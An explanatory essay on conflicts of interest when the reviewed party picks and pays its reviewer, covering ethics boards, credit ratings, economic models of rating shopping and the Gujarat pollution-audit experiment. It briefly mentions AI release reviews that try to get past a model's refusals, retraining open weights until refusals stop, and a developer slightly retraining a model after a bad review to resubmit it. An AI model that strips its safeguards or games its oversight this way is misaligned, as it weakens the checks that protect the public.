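# Reviewers chosen and paid by the reviewed: research ethics boards, credit ratings and AI release review

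## How review works when the reviewed party chooses and pays the reviewer

In many fields, a company or researcher needs an outsider's approval, or at least an outsider's opinion, before going ahead. A drug company needs an ethics board to approve its clinical trial. A corporation that wants to borrow by selling bonds needs a rating agency to grade them. An AI developer may ask an outside group to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The company or researcher under review (the *reviewed party*) often chooses and pays the reviewer, and critics have long suspected that these reviewers go easy on their clients. Some ethics boards and most rating agencies have worked this way for about half a century, long enough to leave a record. AI review is much younger, so much of the evidence about its incentives has to come from the older fields.

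### Ethics boards and their fees

An institutional review board (IRB) is the committee that must approve most US research on human subjects before it starts. The system dates to a 1974 law that Congress passed after the exposure of the Tuskegee study. Government researchers in that study never offered penicillin to the men with syphilis they were observing. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a study by Congress's auditors, describes the review procedure. A board has at least five members with varied backgrounds, who read the research plan, called the protocol, and the consent form that subjects will sign. They ask whether the researchers have kept the risks down, whether subjects will learn enough to decide whether to take part, and whether the selection of subjects is fair. The board can approve the study, demand changes or refuse. If the study carries more than minimal risk, the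 board must review it again at least once a year.

Most boards are based in universities. A commercial IRB is a for-profit board, independent of the research site, that charges fees for its reviews. Such boards now handle a large share of US drug trials. Research sponsors, mostly makers of drugs and medical devices, hire them directly, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards* (1998).

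Commercial review boards charge by the task. Advarra, one of the two largest, charges $3,100 for the first review of a study at a single site, according to its *IRB Fee Schedule* (2025). For a study at several sites, it charges $1,755 for the protocol and $1,345 for each site, so a trial with fifty sites would bring in $69,005 at the start and the same sum again at each continuing review. Amendments to the protocol cost $610 or $810 per site. Advarra also sells consulting, and for $3,000 it will draft a later-stage drug trial's consent form, which is one of the documents an IRB has to judge.

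WCG IRB, Advarra's main rival, states in *Fees* that it charges the same whatever the board decides and bills only after the review. This rules out a bonus for approval, but the company can still lose income when its board refuses a study, because that study will need no annual reviews or amendments and the sponsor may take its next one elsewhere. Non-commercial boards also charge fees. Stanford IRB's *Industry Fees for IRB Review* lists a 2026 price of $3,500 for the first review of an industry-sponsored trial, which is more than Advarra charged in 2025.

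### Credit ratings and the move to issuer-pays

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The borrower, or issuer, usually knows more than the lender about the chances of repayment. A credit rating is a grade that expresses an agency's opinion of those chances. On the best-known scale, the top grade is AAA, and anything below BBB counts as "speculative", or junk.

At first investors paid for credit ratings, as the economist Lawrence White recounts in *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis*. John Moody published his first ratings, mostly of railroad bonds, in 1909, and he and his competitors sold them to investors in thick manuals. In 1936 regulators barred banks from buying bonds classed as speculative in "recognized rating manuals". State insurance regulators later tied the capital that insurers had to hold to the ratings of their bonds, and in 1975 the Securities and Exchange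 Commission created an official category of recognized agencies, with Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch as its first members. In White's account, the regulators had given private opinions the force of law. Banks now had to follow the ratings whether or not they believed them, and an issuer without a good rating lost a large class of buyers.

In the early 1970s the big agencies switched from *investor-pays*, where the users of the rating pay for it, to *issuer-pays*, where the borrower does. Nobody has established why. One common explanation is that photocopiers let investors copy a friend's manual instead of buying their own, which threatened the agencies' income from sales. Another is that the Penn Central railroad's bankruptcy in 1970 frightened bond buyers, which made issuers willing to pay for a rating that showed they were sound. Both explanations could be true, and the rules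 just described must have made issuers even more willing to pay.

### Release reviews and open weights

A *release review* is an outside assessment of an AI model's risks, made before the developer decides whether and how to release it. The reviewers might ask the model to find and exploit security holes in software or to guide someone through making a pathogen, and they might try to get past its refusals. They then report what they found. An IRB can forbid a study, but a release reviewer usually can't block a release, so "approval" here means only that the reviewer reported no risk grave enough to hold the model back.

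The harm a mistaken approval can do depends on how the model is released. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send in requests can watch for misuse, tighten its filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. A developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model *open-weight*. Users can then run it without the developer's filters and retrain it until it stops refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

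Suppose a reviewer misses a dangerous ability, and misuse of it does harm at a rate *h*. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the total harm is roughly *h* × *t*, where *t* is the time it takes to notice the problem and shut off access. If the weights are public, the developer can't shut off access, and the harm continues until defenses elsewhere catch up or the model falls out of use. By contrast, an ethics board that has erred can halt the trial, and a rating agency can at least downgrade the bond, although this does little for investors who already hold it. The same leniency in a reviewer therefore does more damage when the developer plans to publish the weights.

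This argument is about the consequences of error and does not settle whether open release is wise. Published weights let outsiders study and adapt a model, and releasing another set adds little danger where equally capable weights are already available.

### Four powers that can come apart

To say that a company "hires its own reviewer" runs together four powers, and a company can hold some of them without the others.

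The first is the reviewed party's power to choose its reviewer. In 1999 Swiss authorities learned that clinical trials in Basel had recruited asylum seekers. The local director of the ethics board overseeing the trials also ran the research company. The canton then gave its boards exclusive jurisdiction, so a sponsor there cannot choose its board, no matter who pays for the board. The case appears in *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* (2006), a printed debate in which the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel defended commercial boards and Trudo Lemmens and Carl Elliott argued against them.

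A company can pay for a review without choosing the reviewer. A drug company that runs a trial at Stanford pays the university's ethics board, but the company chose the hospital, and that choice normally determines which board reviews the trial.

A reviewed party that neither chooses nor pays its reviewer can still control what the reviewer may see and which questions it may ask. Egan-Jones, a small rating agency, collects its fees from investors, so issuers don't directly control its income. But such an agency still depends on the issuer for any information that isn't public. Bae, Driss and Roberts (2017), in *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?*, a review of the academic evidence, describe a US rule from 2000 that stopped companies from passing confidential information to favored investors but still let them share it with rating agencies.

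The reviewed party's last power is to decide whether anyone else sees the result. The head of Fitch said in 2012 that Credit Suisse had dropped Fitch's rating from a mortgage-backed security, a bond backed by pooled home loans, because two rivals had rated it AAA and Fitch took a harsher view. Although Credit Suisse hadn't gotten the grade it wanted from Fitch, it could still keep Fitch's grade off the deal. An AI developer might have the same power over a public institute that tested its model at taxpayers' expense but needed the developer's permission to publish.

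### Shopping, catering and capture

*Forum shopping* means approaching several reviewers and using only the most favorable. Bae and colleagues recount how the investment firm Redwood Trust approached two agencies in 2010 about a new mortgage bond. S&P had reservations about parts of the deal, so Redwood chose Moody's and sold more than $200 million of bonds with a top rating. In research ethics, the practice is called IRB shopping. In 1998, HHS Office of Inspector General staff reported that little prevented it, since a sponsor whose plan one board had faulted could contract with another without mentioning the first. Some commercial boards wanted a federal rule requiring sponsors to disclose earlier reviews.

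Bae and colleagues stress that shopping can inflate results even when every reviewer is honest. Suppose a bond deserves a 5 on some scale, and three agencies each report 4, 5 or 6 with equal probability, independently of one another. Each agency is right on average. If the issuer publishes only the highest of the three grades, the published grade will be 6 in 19 cases out of 27, 5 in seven cases and 4 in one, for an average of about 5.7. Investors who take the published grade at face value will overpay.

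*Catering* occurs when a reviewer relaxes its standard to win or keep a client. *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*, which White wrote for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, describes the standard case, in which an agency shades a rating upward so that the issuer will not take its business elsewhere. Shopping and catering reinforce each other, since an agency that keeps losing deals to a more lenient competitor has a reason to relax its own standard. However, they call for different remedies. Making companies disclose every review they sought would expose shopping, but it would do much less about a reviewer that had relaxed its standard before anyone asked for a second opinion.

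*Capture* means that a reviewer has come to serve the reviewed party's interest instead of the public's, and it may do so without weighing any particular fee. Money can lead to capture, and so can familiarity, which can affect a university board whose members judge the protocols of colleagues they see regularly.

### The case for a paying client

Defenders of the arrangement can accept that it contains a conflict of interest and still argue that paying for review gets the client things that volunteers don't provide. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that members of hospital boards almost always served unpaid and had many other demands on their time. Commercial boards paid their members, and one met four times a week. The commercial boards reported reaching a first decision in about 11 days on average, compared with about 37 at the academic centers the inspectors visited. They also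 had no ties of friendship to the researchers, a point Emanuel emphasized in 2006. He added that a university wants the research money and prestige as badly as any company does.

Lestou, Ondrusek and Blajchman (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, a letter from members of a Canadian for-profit board, also argued that the conflict does not affect the people who vote. Their board's reviewers were outside consultants who were paid for their time, held no share in the company and gained nothing from approving a study. Lemmens and Elliott replied in their own *Research Ethics Boards* (2006) that the conflicts of academic boards do not remove those of commercial ones, and that a board that performs well despite a conflict still has the conflict. That seems right, but it establishes only that the incentive exists, not how much it affects decisions.

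Concern for reputation may limit a rating agency's incentive to inflate ratings. Issuers pay for ratings because investors believe them, so an agency that gives undeserved AAAs damages the credibility it sells. White observes that the issuer-pays model was used for decades before it failed in the mortgage crisis of 2007–2008, and he blames regulators' reliance on ratings more than who paid for them. The investor-pays model has its own weakness, which is that investors can use ratings others have bought, as they once did with photocopies. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, show in a formal model that investor-pays is efficient unless investors can free-ride on one another's purchases.

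How well reputation keeps reviewers honest must depend on whose opinion they need. Bond investors can see defaults and stop trusting a rating agency, at least where the rules leave them free to. Subjects in a drug trial have no say in which board reviews it, but the sponsor often does, and commercial boards advertise speed and efficiency to sponsors, according to Lemmens and Elliott. In such a market, a reputation for being accommodating could even help a board win business.

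### What would count as evidence of leniency

A high approval rate is weak evidence that a board is lax. Officials of commercial boards told the HHS Office of Inspector General that drug and device makers tend to submit carefully prepared protocols that need few changes. If so, even a strict board might approve nearly all of them. Counts of official reprimands also mislead. Emanuel pointed out that the Food and Drug Administration had sent only one warning letter to a for-profit board, compared with hundreds to boards at nonprofit institutions. But nonprofit institutions have far more boards. GAO found that independent boards made up 2 percent of the active boards on the federal register in 2021. Emanuel also noted that the federal Office for Human Research Protections had never suspended a for-profit board. Shamoo and Woeckner (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, objected that the absence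 of suspensions meant nothing because the office regulates institutions, not boards.

Better evidence would be approvals that later prove wrong, such as an AAA bond that defaults, a trial that exposes its subjects to a risk the board should have caught, or an AI model that passes review and later shows an ability the reviewers should have found. Careful reviewers also make mistakes, so the evidence has to show that reviewers chosen and paid by the reviewed party make more wrong approvals than reviewers who handle similar cases but are chosen or paid by someone else. The comparison should also include wrong refusals, because a board that rejected every study would never approve a bad one but would block all the good ones.

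Such a comparison has not been possible for ethics boards. Emanuel conceded in 2006 that no validated measure of an IRB's quality existed and that nobody had directly compared for-profit and nonprofit boards. In 2023 GAO found that the responsible federal agencies had still not assessed how well IRB reviews protect research subjects. Credit ratings are easier to study because defaults are public and several agencies often grade the same bond. Economists could also compare ratings before and after S&P switched to issuer-pays in 1974, when Moody's had already made the change. But researchers cannot observe the ratings that issuers asked for and then dropped, as Bae and colleagues point out.

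## What economic models predict about paid reviewers

Because much of the evidence is hidden, economists have used formal models to work out when a paid reviewer would be lenient. A model can show which assumptions lead to leniency, and so where to look for it, but it cannot prove that any real reviewer was lenient. Most of these models describe credit ratings and date from the years after the mortgage crisis of 2007–2008, but most of their reasoning also applies to reviews of products other than bonds.

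### What shopping can do by itself

Suppose that each reviewer wrongly clears an unsafe product 20 percent of the time. A company that must accept the verdict of one assigned reviewer has a 20 percent chance of getting such a product cleared. If the company can instead consult three reviewers, whose errors are independent, and use any clearance it gets, it fails only when all three refuse. The probability of that is 0.8³, so the company's chance of success rises to 48.8 percent, even though no reviewer has lowered its standard. With five reviewers, its chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67.2 percent.

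Real reviewers' errors are unlikely to be independent, since reviewers often use the same data and similar tests. A simple way to model this is to assume that all the reviewers reach the same verdict with probability *c* and otherwise judge independently. The correlation between any two reviewers' errors is then also *c*, and the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers gives a wrong clearance is *c* × 0.2 + (1 − *c*) × (1 − 0.8ⁿ).

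| Correlation of errors (*c*) | One reviewer | Best of three | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 48.8% | 67.2% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 41.6% | 55.4% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 34.4% | 43.6% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

When reviewers tend to make the same errors, a company gains less by shopping among them, and it gains nothing if they always reach the same verdict. But correlated errors also weaken the obvious safeguard of requiring several clearances. Three reviewers would all wrongly clear the unsafe product 0.8 percent of the time if their errors were independent, but 10.4 percent of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

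Shopping for reviewers also helps safe products overcome mistaken refusals. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 10 percent of safe products, a company with a safe product and three independent reviewers to choose from will almost always find one who clears it. But a clearance is then weaker evidence that a product is safe. If half of all products are unsafe and each reviewer wrongly clears 20 percent of those, about 18 percent of the products cleared by a single assigned reviewer are unsafe, compared with about 33 percent when companies can choose among three.

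### Honest agencies and complex bonds

Skreta and Veldkamp pointed out in a summary of their research that issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, and that upgrades were more common than downgrades until shortly before the crisis. If paying for ratings was to blame, something must have changed to make it dangerous. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), they proposed that assets had become more complex. They assumed that every agency was honest to isolate the effect of issuers shopping for ratings.

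In their model, an issuer has a fixed quantity of an asset to sell and can consult two agencies. Each agency's rating equals the asset's true payoff plus a random error that averages zero, and a more complex asset is by definition one with larger errors. The issuer asks one agency for a private "shadow rating" and then decides whether to ask the other. It can publish both ratings, only the higher one, or neither, and it pays an extra fee for each rating it publishes. Investors then bid for the asset, and the price works out as

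price = (expected payoff − *ρ* × variance × quantity) / *r*,

where *ρ* measures how much investors dislike risk and *r* is the return on a safe asset. Publishing a second rating reduces the variance, which raises the price. But if the second rating is low, it also reduces the expected payoff. The issuer therefore publishes the lower rating only when it is close enough to the higher one.

For a simple asset, the two agencies give nearly the same rating, so the issuer gains little by choosing between them. As complexity grows, the ratings spread apart and the higher one overstates the asset's quality by more. If the errors follow a bell curve, the higher of two independent ratings is on average about 0.56 standard deviations too high, so doubling the typical error doubles the exaggeration. In Skreta and Veldkamp's numerical example, the average bias in published ratings rose to roughly 30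 percent. The bias then collapsed for extremely complex assets, because their ratings contained so little information that issuers stopped buying them. Skreta and Veldkamp chose the numbers to illustrate the pattern, so the 30 percent is not an estimate of the bias in any real market.

An issuer that expects to shop for ratings may prefer a complicated asset, because the more ratings vary, the higher the best one is likely to be. If it had to publish every rating it obtained, it would prefer a simple asset, which investors consider less risky. The market moved toward complexity before the crisis. Skreta and Veldkamp cite figures for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities that divide the payments from a pool of loans or bonds into layers of different risk. Sales of CDOs built from other structured products grew from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006.

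In the model, mandatory disclosure removes the bias, but Skreta and Veldkamp doubt that it would work so well in practice. Issuers often restructure a deal after an unwelcome shadow rating, and even a tiny change can make the old rating inapplicable. An AI developer could similarly retrain a model slightly after a bad review and submit it as a new version.

### Whether buyers can correct for shopping

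Skreta and Veldkamp also assume that investors take published ratings at face value. They defend this by noting that investors' past experience came mostly from simple bonds, whose ratings had little bias to notice. Even a rational investor would have needed some years of results from complex securities to discover that their ratings had become too high.

If investors did understand that issuers hide their worse ratings, shopping would stop working. They would treat a missing rating as a bad one. An issuer with a mediocre second rating would then publish it to avoid being mistaken for an issuer with a terrible one, and for the same reason issuers would publish nearly every rating they had hidden. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013), in *The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings*, describe a model by Sangiorgi and Spatt in which shopping still inflates ratings but does no harm,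 because rational investors allow for it.

How reassuring this is depends on who bears the risk. Bond investors who suspect that an issuer shopped for a favorable rating can offer less for the bond, although regulation left many banks and pension funds little room to act on such suspicions. People harmed by the misuse of an AI model can't protect themselves this way, because they haven't bought anything.

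### When leniency pays

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) drops the assumption that agencies are honest. In its model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. Only bad investments can default, and they do so with probability *p*. The agency studies the investment and reaches the right conclusion with probability *e*. It then offers the issuer a report of "good" or "bad", and the issuer pays only if it publishes the report. Issuers won't pay to publish a "bad" report, so the agency earns nothing when it honestly reports that an investment is bad.

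Suppose the agency has concluded that an investment is bad. If it reports "good" anyway, it collects its fee. With probability *e* × *p*, however, the investment really is bad and defaults, and investors then discover the lie and ignore the agency's reports from then on. If the agency's future business is worth *V*, it lies when

fee > *e* × *p* × *V*.

With *e* at 90 percent and *p* at 30 percent, the chance of exposure is 27 percent. The agency would lie only for a fee worth more than 27 percent of all its future business. Few single fees could be that large, so on these numbers reputation works very well. But this result depends on investors always being able to distinguish a lie from an honest mistake after a default, an assumption that Bolton and colleagues themselves call "somewhat extreme". If investors could do so only one time in ten, the threshold would drop to 2.7 percent.

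The fee an agency can charge depends on who buys the investments it rates. Bolton and colleagues divide investors into sophisticated ones, who understand the agency's incentives, and trusting ones, who believe whatever it publishes. A trusting investor might be a pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on how the investments turn out. The more trusting investors there are, the more an undeserved "good" rating is worth to the issuer and the more the agency can charge for it. In a boom, investors have less reason to check ratings and fewer investments default, so the agency gains more from lying and is less likely to be caught.

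A single fee also understates the temptation to be lenient, since a client whose product is refused may take all its later business elsewhere. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a reviewer expects $100 million of income over the coming years and would lose a client for good by refusing its product. If the reviewer wrongly clears the product and the public finds out, it loses half of that $100 million. The expected cost of leniency is then $10 million (0.2 × $50 million) if the chance of exposure is 20 percent, and $2.5 million if it is 5 percent. A reviewer that cared only about money would clear the product if the client's future business was worth more than this expected cost.

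| Client's share of income | Income lost by refusing | Decision if the chance of exposure is 20% | Decision if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2 million | Refuse | Refuse |
| 5% | $5 million | Refuse | Clear |
| 20% | $20 million | Clear | Clear |

Leniency pays when the client's share of the reviewer's income is larger than the chance of exposure multiplied by the fraction of income that exposure would destroy. A reviewer with hundreds of small clients can afford to lose any one of them, but a reviewer with four equal clients gets a quarter of its income from each, and in this example only an exposure risk above 50 percent would keep it strict. Leniency also becomes more profitable when errors take longer to discover. If half of the $100 million arrived before anyone discovered the error, exposure would cost $25 million instead of $50 million, and any client with a share above 5 percent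 would be worth pleasing even at the higher risk of exposure.

Bolton and colleagues derive a similar result, in which repeat clients and clients with large deals are more likely to receive inflated ratings. Such clients were common in the market they had in mind. They cite the Securities and Exchange Commission's finding that 12 arrangers accounted for 80 percent of a sample of subprime mortgage deals.

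### How an agency can spend its reputation

Bolton and colleagues mostly treat the value of a good reputation as fixed. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, let it change over time. They wanted to test the rating agencies' defense that deliberate laxity would be too dangerous because their reputations were at stake.

In their model, honesty is profitable for an agency when its reputation is valuable enough, but that honesty may not last. As Bolton and colleagues summarize the result, an agency may rate accurately for a while to build credibility and then exploit it by selling inflated ratings. Investors lose confidence when those ratings fail, and the cycle can begin again. The incentive to be honest also weakens as more of the agency's business comes from complex products, which fits the comparison in the table above. An agency that earns most of its income from ordinary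 corporate bonds risks all of that income when it inflates a CDO's rating. If CDOs become its main business, it has much more to gain from inflation and relatively little other income to lose.

The possibility of such cycles weakens White's point that issuer-pays was used for decades before it failed. Those decades show that reputation was enough to keep agencies honest about the products they were rating then. They are much weaker evidence about products that agencies had barely rated, since an agency has no track record to damage in a new market.

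Fulghieri and colleagues give another reason why reputation cannot remove all leniency. In their model, some agencies are ethical and always tell the truth, while others are opportunistic and maximize profit. Investors don't know which kind an agency is and learn from results. When a highly rated firm fails, they have to decide whether the firm was unlucky or its rating was too high.

Suppose investors initially see a 50 percent chance that the agency is ethical. Half of all firms are good. Good firms fail one time in five, and bad firms always fail. Investors expect an opportunistic agency to give top ratings to half of the bad firms. After one top-rated firm fails, Bayes' rule lowers their estimate that the agency is ethical to about 22 percent. If good firms failed half the time, the same event would lower it only to 33 percent, because bad luck would be a more plausible explanation.

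If investors expected opportunistic agencies never to inflate ratings, they would attribute every failure to luck and their belief would stay at 50 percent. An agency could then inflate without any penalty, so perfect honesty cannot last in this model.

### What more competitors do

Most of the models suggest, though for different reasons, that competition may not discipline paid reviewers the way it disciplines sellers in most markets. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, where every agency is honest, an extra agency gives the issuer another rating to choose from. Bias rises if the issuer uses the new agency and otherwise stays the same.

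In Bolton and colleagues' model, when two agencies report, a second "good" adds less to the price than the first, so each agency can charge less and gains less from inflating. But each agency probably has less future business to protect, and the issuer can hide an honest "bad" from one agency and publish a mistaken "good" from the other. For a wide range of assumptions, Bolton and colleagues find that two agencies serve the market less well than one, even when they are no more inclined to inflate. A second opinion would help investors, but they often don't see it. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010) studied the trade-off between fees and reputation in *Credit Rating and Competition* and concluded that competing agencies inflate more than a monopolist does.

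*Race to the Top* (Wang and Xu, 2015) shows most clearly how shopping can lead to catering. In its model, an issuer asks several agencies for private ratings, publishes the highest and pays that agency a publication fee. An agency loses reputation only if its published rating turns out to be wrong, and it loses more when the error is larger. An inflated rating that the issuer doesn't choose therefore doesn't hurt its reputation. Only a monopolist always reports the truth. With more rivals, an agency needs a higher rating to win, so inflation rises with the number of agencies. It also rises with the publication fee.

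Wang and Xu then change one rule to let agencies publish their ratings whether or not the issuer selects them. An agency that publishes an inflated rating is now certain to damage its reputation, while its chance of winning the fee falls as the number of competitors grows, so more competition leads to less inflation. When a third party pays for the ratings, the conflict of interest disappears and all the agencies report truthfully, because exaggeration earns them nothing. The model leaves open who the third party would be and why it would want accurate reviews.

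Bizzotto studied a different outcome, the effort that issuers put into the quality of what they sell. Competition between agencies can lead to more effort than monopoly when agencies care little about their reputations, but otherwise monopoly leads to more effort. Overall, theory suggests that adding reviewers is risky while the reviewed party can still choose which verdict to publish, but it doesn't establish that more reviewers always means worse reviews.

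### Pressure from the reviewer on the client

In all the models so far, the reviewer fears losing the client. But a reviewer that can publish without the client's consent can also put pressure on the client. Rating agencies call a rating *unsolicited* if the issuer did not request it or pay for it.

Herbert Haas, a former chief financial officer of the German insurer Hannover Re, said a Moody's official told him in 1998 that paying for a rating "could have a positive impact" on the grade. Fulghieri and colleagues recount what followed, citing a 2004 *Washington Post* report. Hannover refused to pay, and within weeks Moody's published an unsolicited rating one notch below S&P's. Over the next two years Moody's lowered its rating twice while still trying to sell Hannover its services. In March 2003 it cut the insurer's debt by another three notches, to junk status according to the report, and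 Hannover's shares fell 10 percent. S&P and A.M. Best, which Hannover paid, continued to rate it highly.

In Fulghieri and colleagues' model, a threat of this kind can be credible because punishing a firm that won't pay improves the agency's reputation. Investors know that the agency could have sold the firm an inflated rating, so when it publishes a harsh one for free, they become more confident that it is honest. This works even if the firm deserved a better rating, because a firm with a bad rating cannot raise money and never gets the chance to prove the agency wrong. Good firms foresee this and pay, and the agency can charge them more than it could without the threat.

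As a result, only weak firms end up with unsolicited ratings, and those ratings are low but deserved. Hannover's case doesn't quite fit, since a strong firm should have paid and a weak one should not have kept high ratings elsewhere. S&P and A.M. Best may have been too generous to a paying client, Moody's may have been too harsh on one that refused, or the agencies may have disagreed. One case cannot settle whether unsolicited ratings are unfairly low, and the statistical studies that Fulghieri and colleagues cite have mixed results.

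Unsolicited ratings could make an agency's standards stricter or looser. They give the agency another way to earn a reputation for toughness, which encourages strictness, but they also raise the fees it can charge for a good rating, including an undeserved one. Fulghieri and colleagues find that standards become stricter when the increase in fees is small and looser when it is large. A reviewer that is free to publish is harder to silence, but if it also sells services to the firms it reviews, it can threaten them with unfavorable reviews.

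### Models in which issuer-pays does well

Not every economic model predicts that a rating system will fail because the issuer pays. *Competition in lending and credit ratings* (Ahmed, 2014), a Federal Reserve staff paper that does not represent the Board's views, concludes that issuer-pays is more efficient than the investor-pays alternatives. In the model, a firm with a risky project can borrow from bond investors, who know only its rating, or from a bank, which can find out how good the firm is but demands a higher return. A single rating agency chooses its fee and how informative its ratings will be.

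Weak firms want vague ratings, which let them pass for average, while strong firms want informative ones. If bank loans are expensive, strong firms have no good alternative to bonds, and the agency provides ratings that reveal only that a firm was willing to pay for one. If bank loans become cheaper, strong firms threaten to leave the bond market, and the agency has to give them informative ratings to keep them. Ahmed reports that ratings did become more informative after two episodes in which bank lending became more available relative to bonds.

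An issuer's willingness to pay the fee also signals quality, because a firm with a poor project may decide that a rating is not worth the price and leave its money in something safe. Most critics overlook this advantage of charging the issuer. However, Ahmed assumes that there is only one agency and that whatever it discloses is truthful, because its reputation is valuable enough. These assumptions rule out both catering and shopping, so his result cannot show that issuer-pays would still work if either occurred. He considers shopping less of a problem for ordinary corporate bonds than for structured products, since both Moody's and S&P rate nearly all such bonds.

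Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, are more optimistic that raters will be honest. In their model, concern for reputation keeps ratings sound, although some distortion always remains because buyers of ratings don't have to disclose them. They place more of the blame on regulators' reliance on ratings. They disagree with Mathis and colleagues largely about how much future income a rater protects by being honest, which can differ between markets.

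In the same paper, Skreta and Veldkamp show that making investors pay for ratings may leave the market with none. Suppose a rating costs $100,000 to produce and sellers compete until they only cover their costs. If 100 investors buy the rating, each pays $1,000, but a lone buyer would have to pay the full $100,000 and would probably go without. If investors expect nobody else to buy, it can therefore happen that nobody does, even when everyone would have been better off sharing the cost. Investors also have less reason to buy a rating when they can learn part of what it contains from the price that better-informed investors offer. Making investors pay does stop issuers from shopping for ratings, but Skreta and Veldkamp think even biased ratings could be better than none. They expect the problem to be smaller where the buyers are large institutions that would each find a rating worth its price.

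### Predictions that data can test

The models predict more lenient reviews for more complex products. Honest mistakes also become more common with complexity, so a high error rate alone doesn't show leniency. But unbiased mistakes should make grades too low as well as too high. If the grades issuers publish are too high much more often than too low, and the gap widens for products that are harder to judge, that points to shopping or catering. The gap should disappear for products so opaque that nobody trusts the reviews.

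The models also predict that reviewers will treat large repeat clients better. Comparing approval rates between large and small clients could mislead, because large clients may also submit better products. It is more informative to compare how often products fail after receiving the same grade from the same reviewer. If large clients' products fail more often, the reviewer probably held them to a lower standard. Shopping for reviewers would produce this pattern only if large clients did more of it.

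If competition does harm, standards should fall when a new reviewer enters the market. Under pure shopping, existing reviewers judge as before and only the selection of published verdicts gets worse, so a product with one published rating should perform worse than a similar product with several. Under catering, existing reviewers become more generous. An economist who can see reviewers' private assessments, as well as the verdicts clients chose to publish, can distinguish shopping from catering.

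Finally, the models predict that reviewers will be most lenient where their errors take longest to come to light or are easiest to blame on bad luck. Credit ratings should be least reliable late in a boom, when few borrowers are defaulting, and for new products with no record of failures. Better detection of errors should make reviewers stricter even if the same clients still choose and pay them. If it doesn't, the models that assume fear of losing future income keeps reviewers honest are wrong.

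## Experiments and inspection data from other audit markets

Some of the best evidence on these predictions comes from outside finance and research ethics. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists and a government regulator changed how pollution auditors were chosen and paid at some factories and kept the old arrangement at others. A second team then remeasured the pollution. Nobody has made this kind of comparison for ethics boards.

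### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, a court order has required Gujarat's more heavily polluting plants to file an environmental audit every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the system. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the wastewater and chimney gas, and sent their readings to the state's pollution control board. The system had safeguards on paper: auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify an auditor who filed false reports.

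Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the low prices supported this. A plant could reportedly get an audit report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and plants that reported paying anything paid about 24,000 on average. Taking and analyzing all the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors therefore cannot have made all the measurements they reported. The board expected false readings and gave the reports only a cursory review.

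### How the experiment worked

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them, the treatment group, to a new system that ran through 2009 and 2010. The other 240, the control group, continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant in the treatment group an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool raised for the study, so no money passed from the plant to its auditor. They also arranged *back-checks*, in which engineers returned to a random 20 percent of the sampling points and measured the same pollutants again. The engineers came from colleges that could not audit plants of this class, and they typically arrived about ten days after the auditor. Auditors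 knew the odds of a back-check but not when one would happen.

The fourth change came in the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. Duflo and colleagues explain in the working-paper version of the study that they scored each auditor by the gap between the auditor's readings and the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

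Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also made unannounced back-checks at a sample of control plants. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with an independent team's findings under both systems.

### What the auditors reported

The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants in the control group met it, and 73 percent of their readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. In the back-checks, only 19 percent of readings fell in that range, and 59 percent were over the limit.

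The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the back-check readings did not. The back-checks would have shown the same cluster if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if regulators had set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to take a proper sample, even when the true reading would have pleased the client.

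Plants knew when their auditor was coming, but the back-checks were a surprise. Some control plants may have run their pollution equipment harder on audit days, in which case part of the gap reflects the plant's deception and not the auditor's. This can't explain most of the gap, however. Treatment plants also knew when their auditors would visit and had at least as much reason to run their equipment harder on those days, yet their gap was far smaller.

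The results for all the pollutants together, calculated from the study's regression estimates, are as follows.

| | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system thus cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent but did not eliminate them. For airborne particles, auditors of plants in the treatment group still placed 39 percent of their readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

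### Emissions and costs

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at the plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

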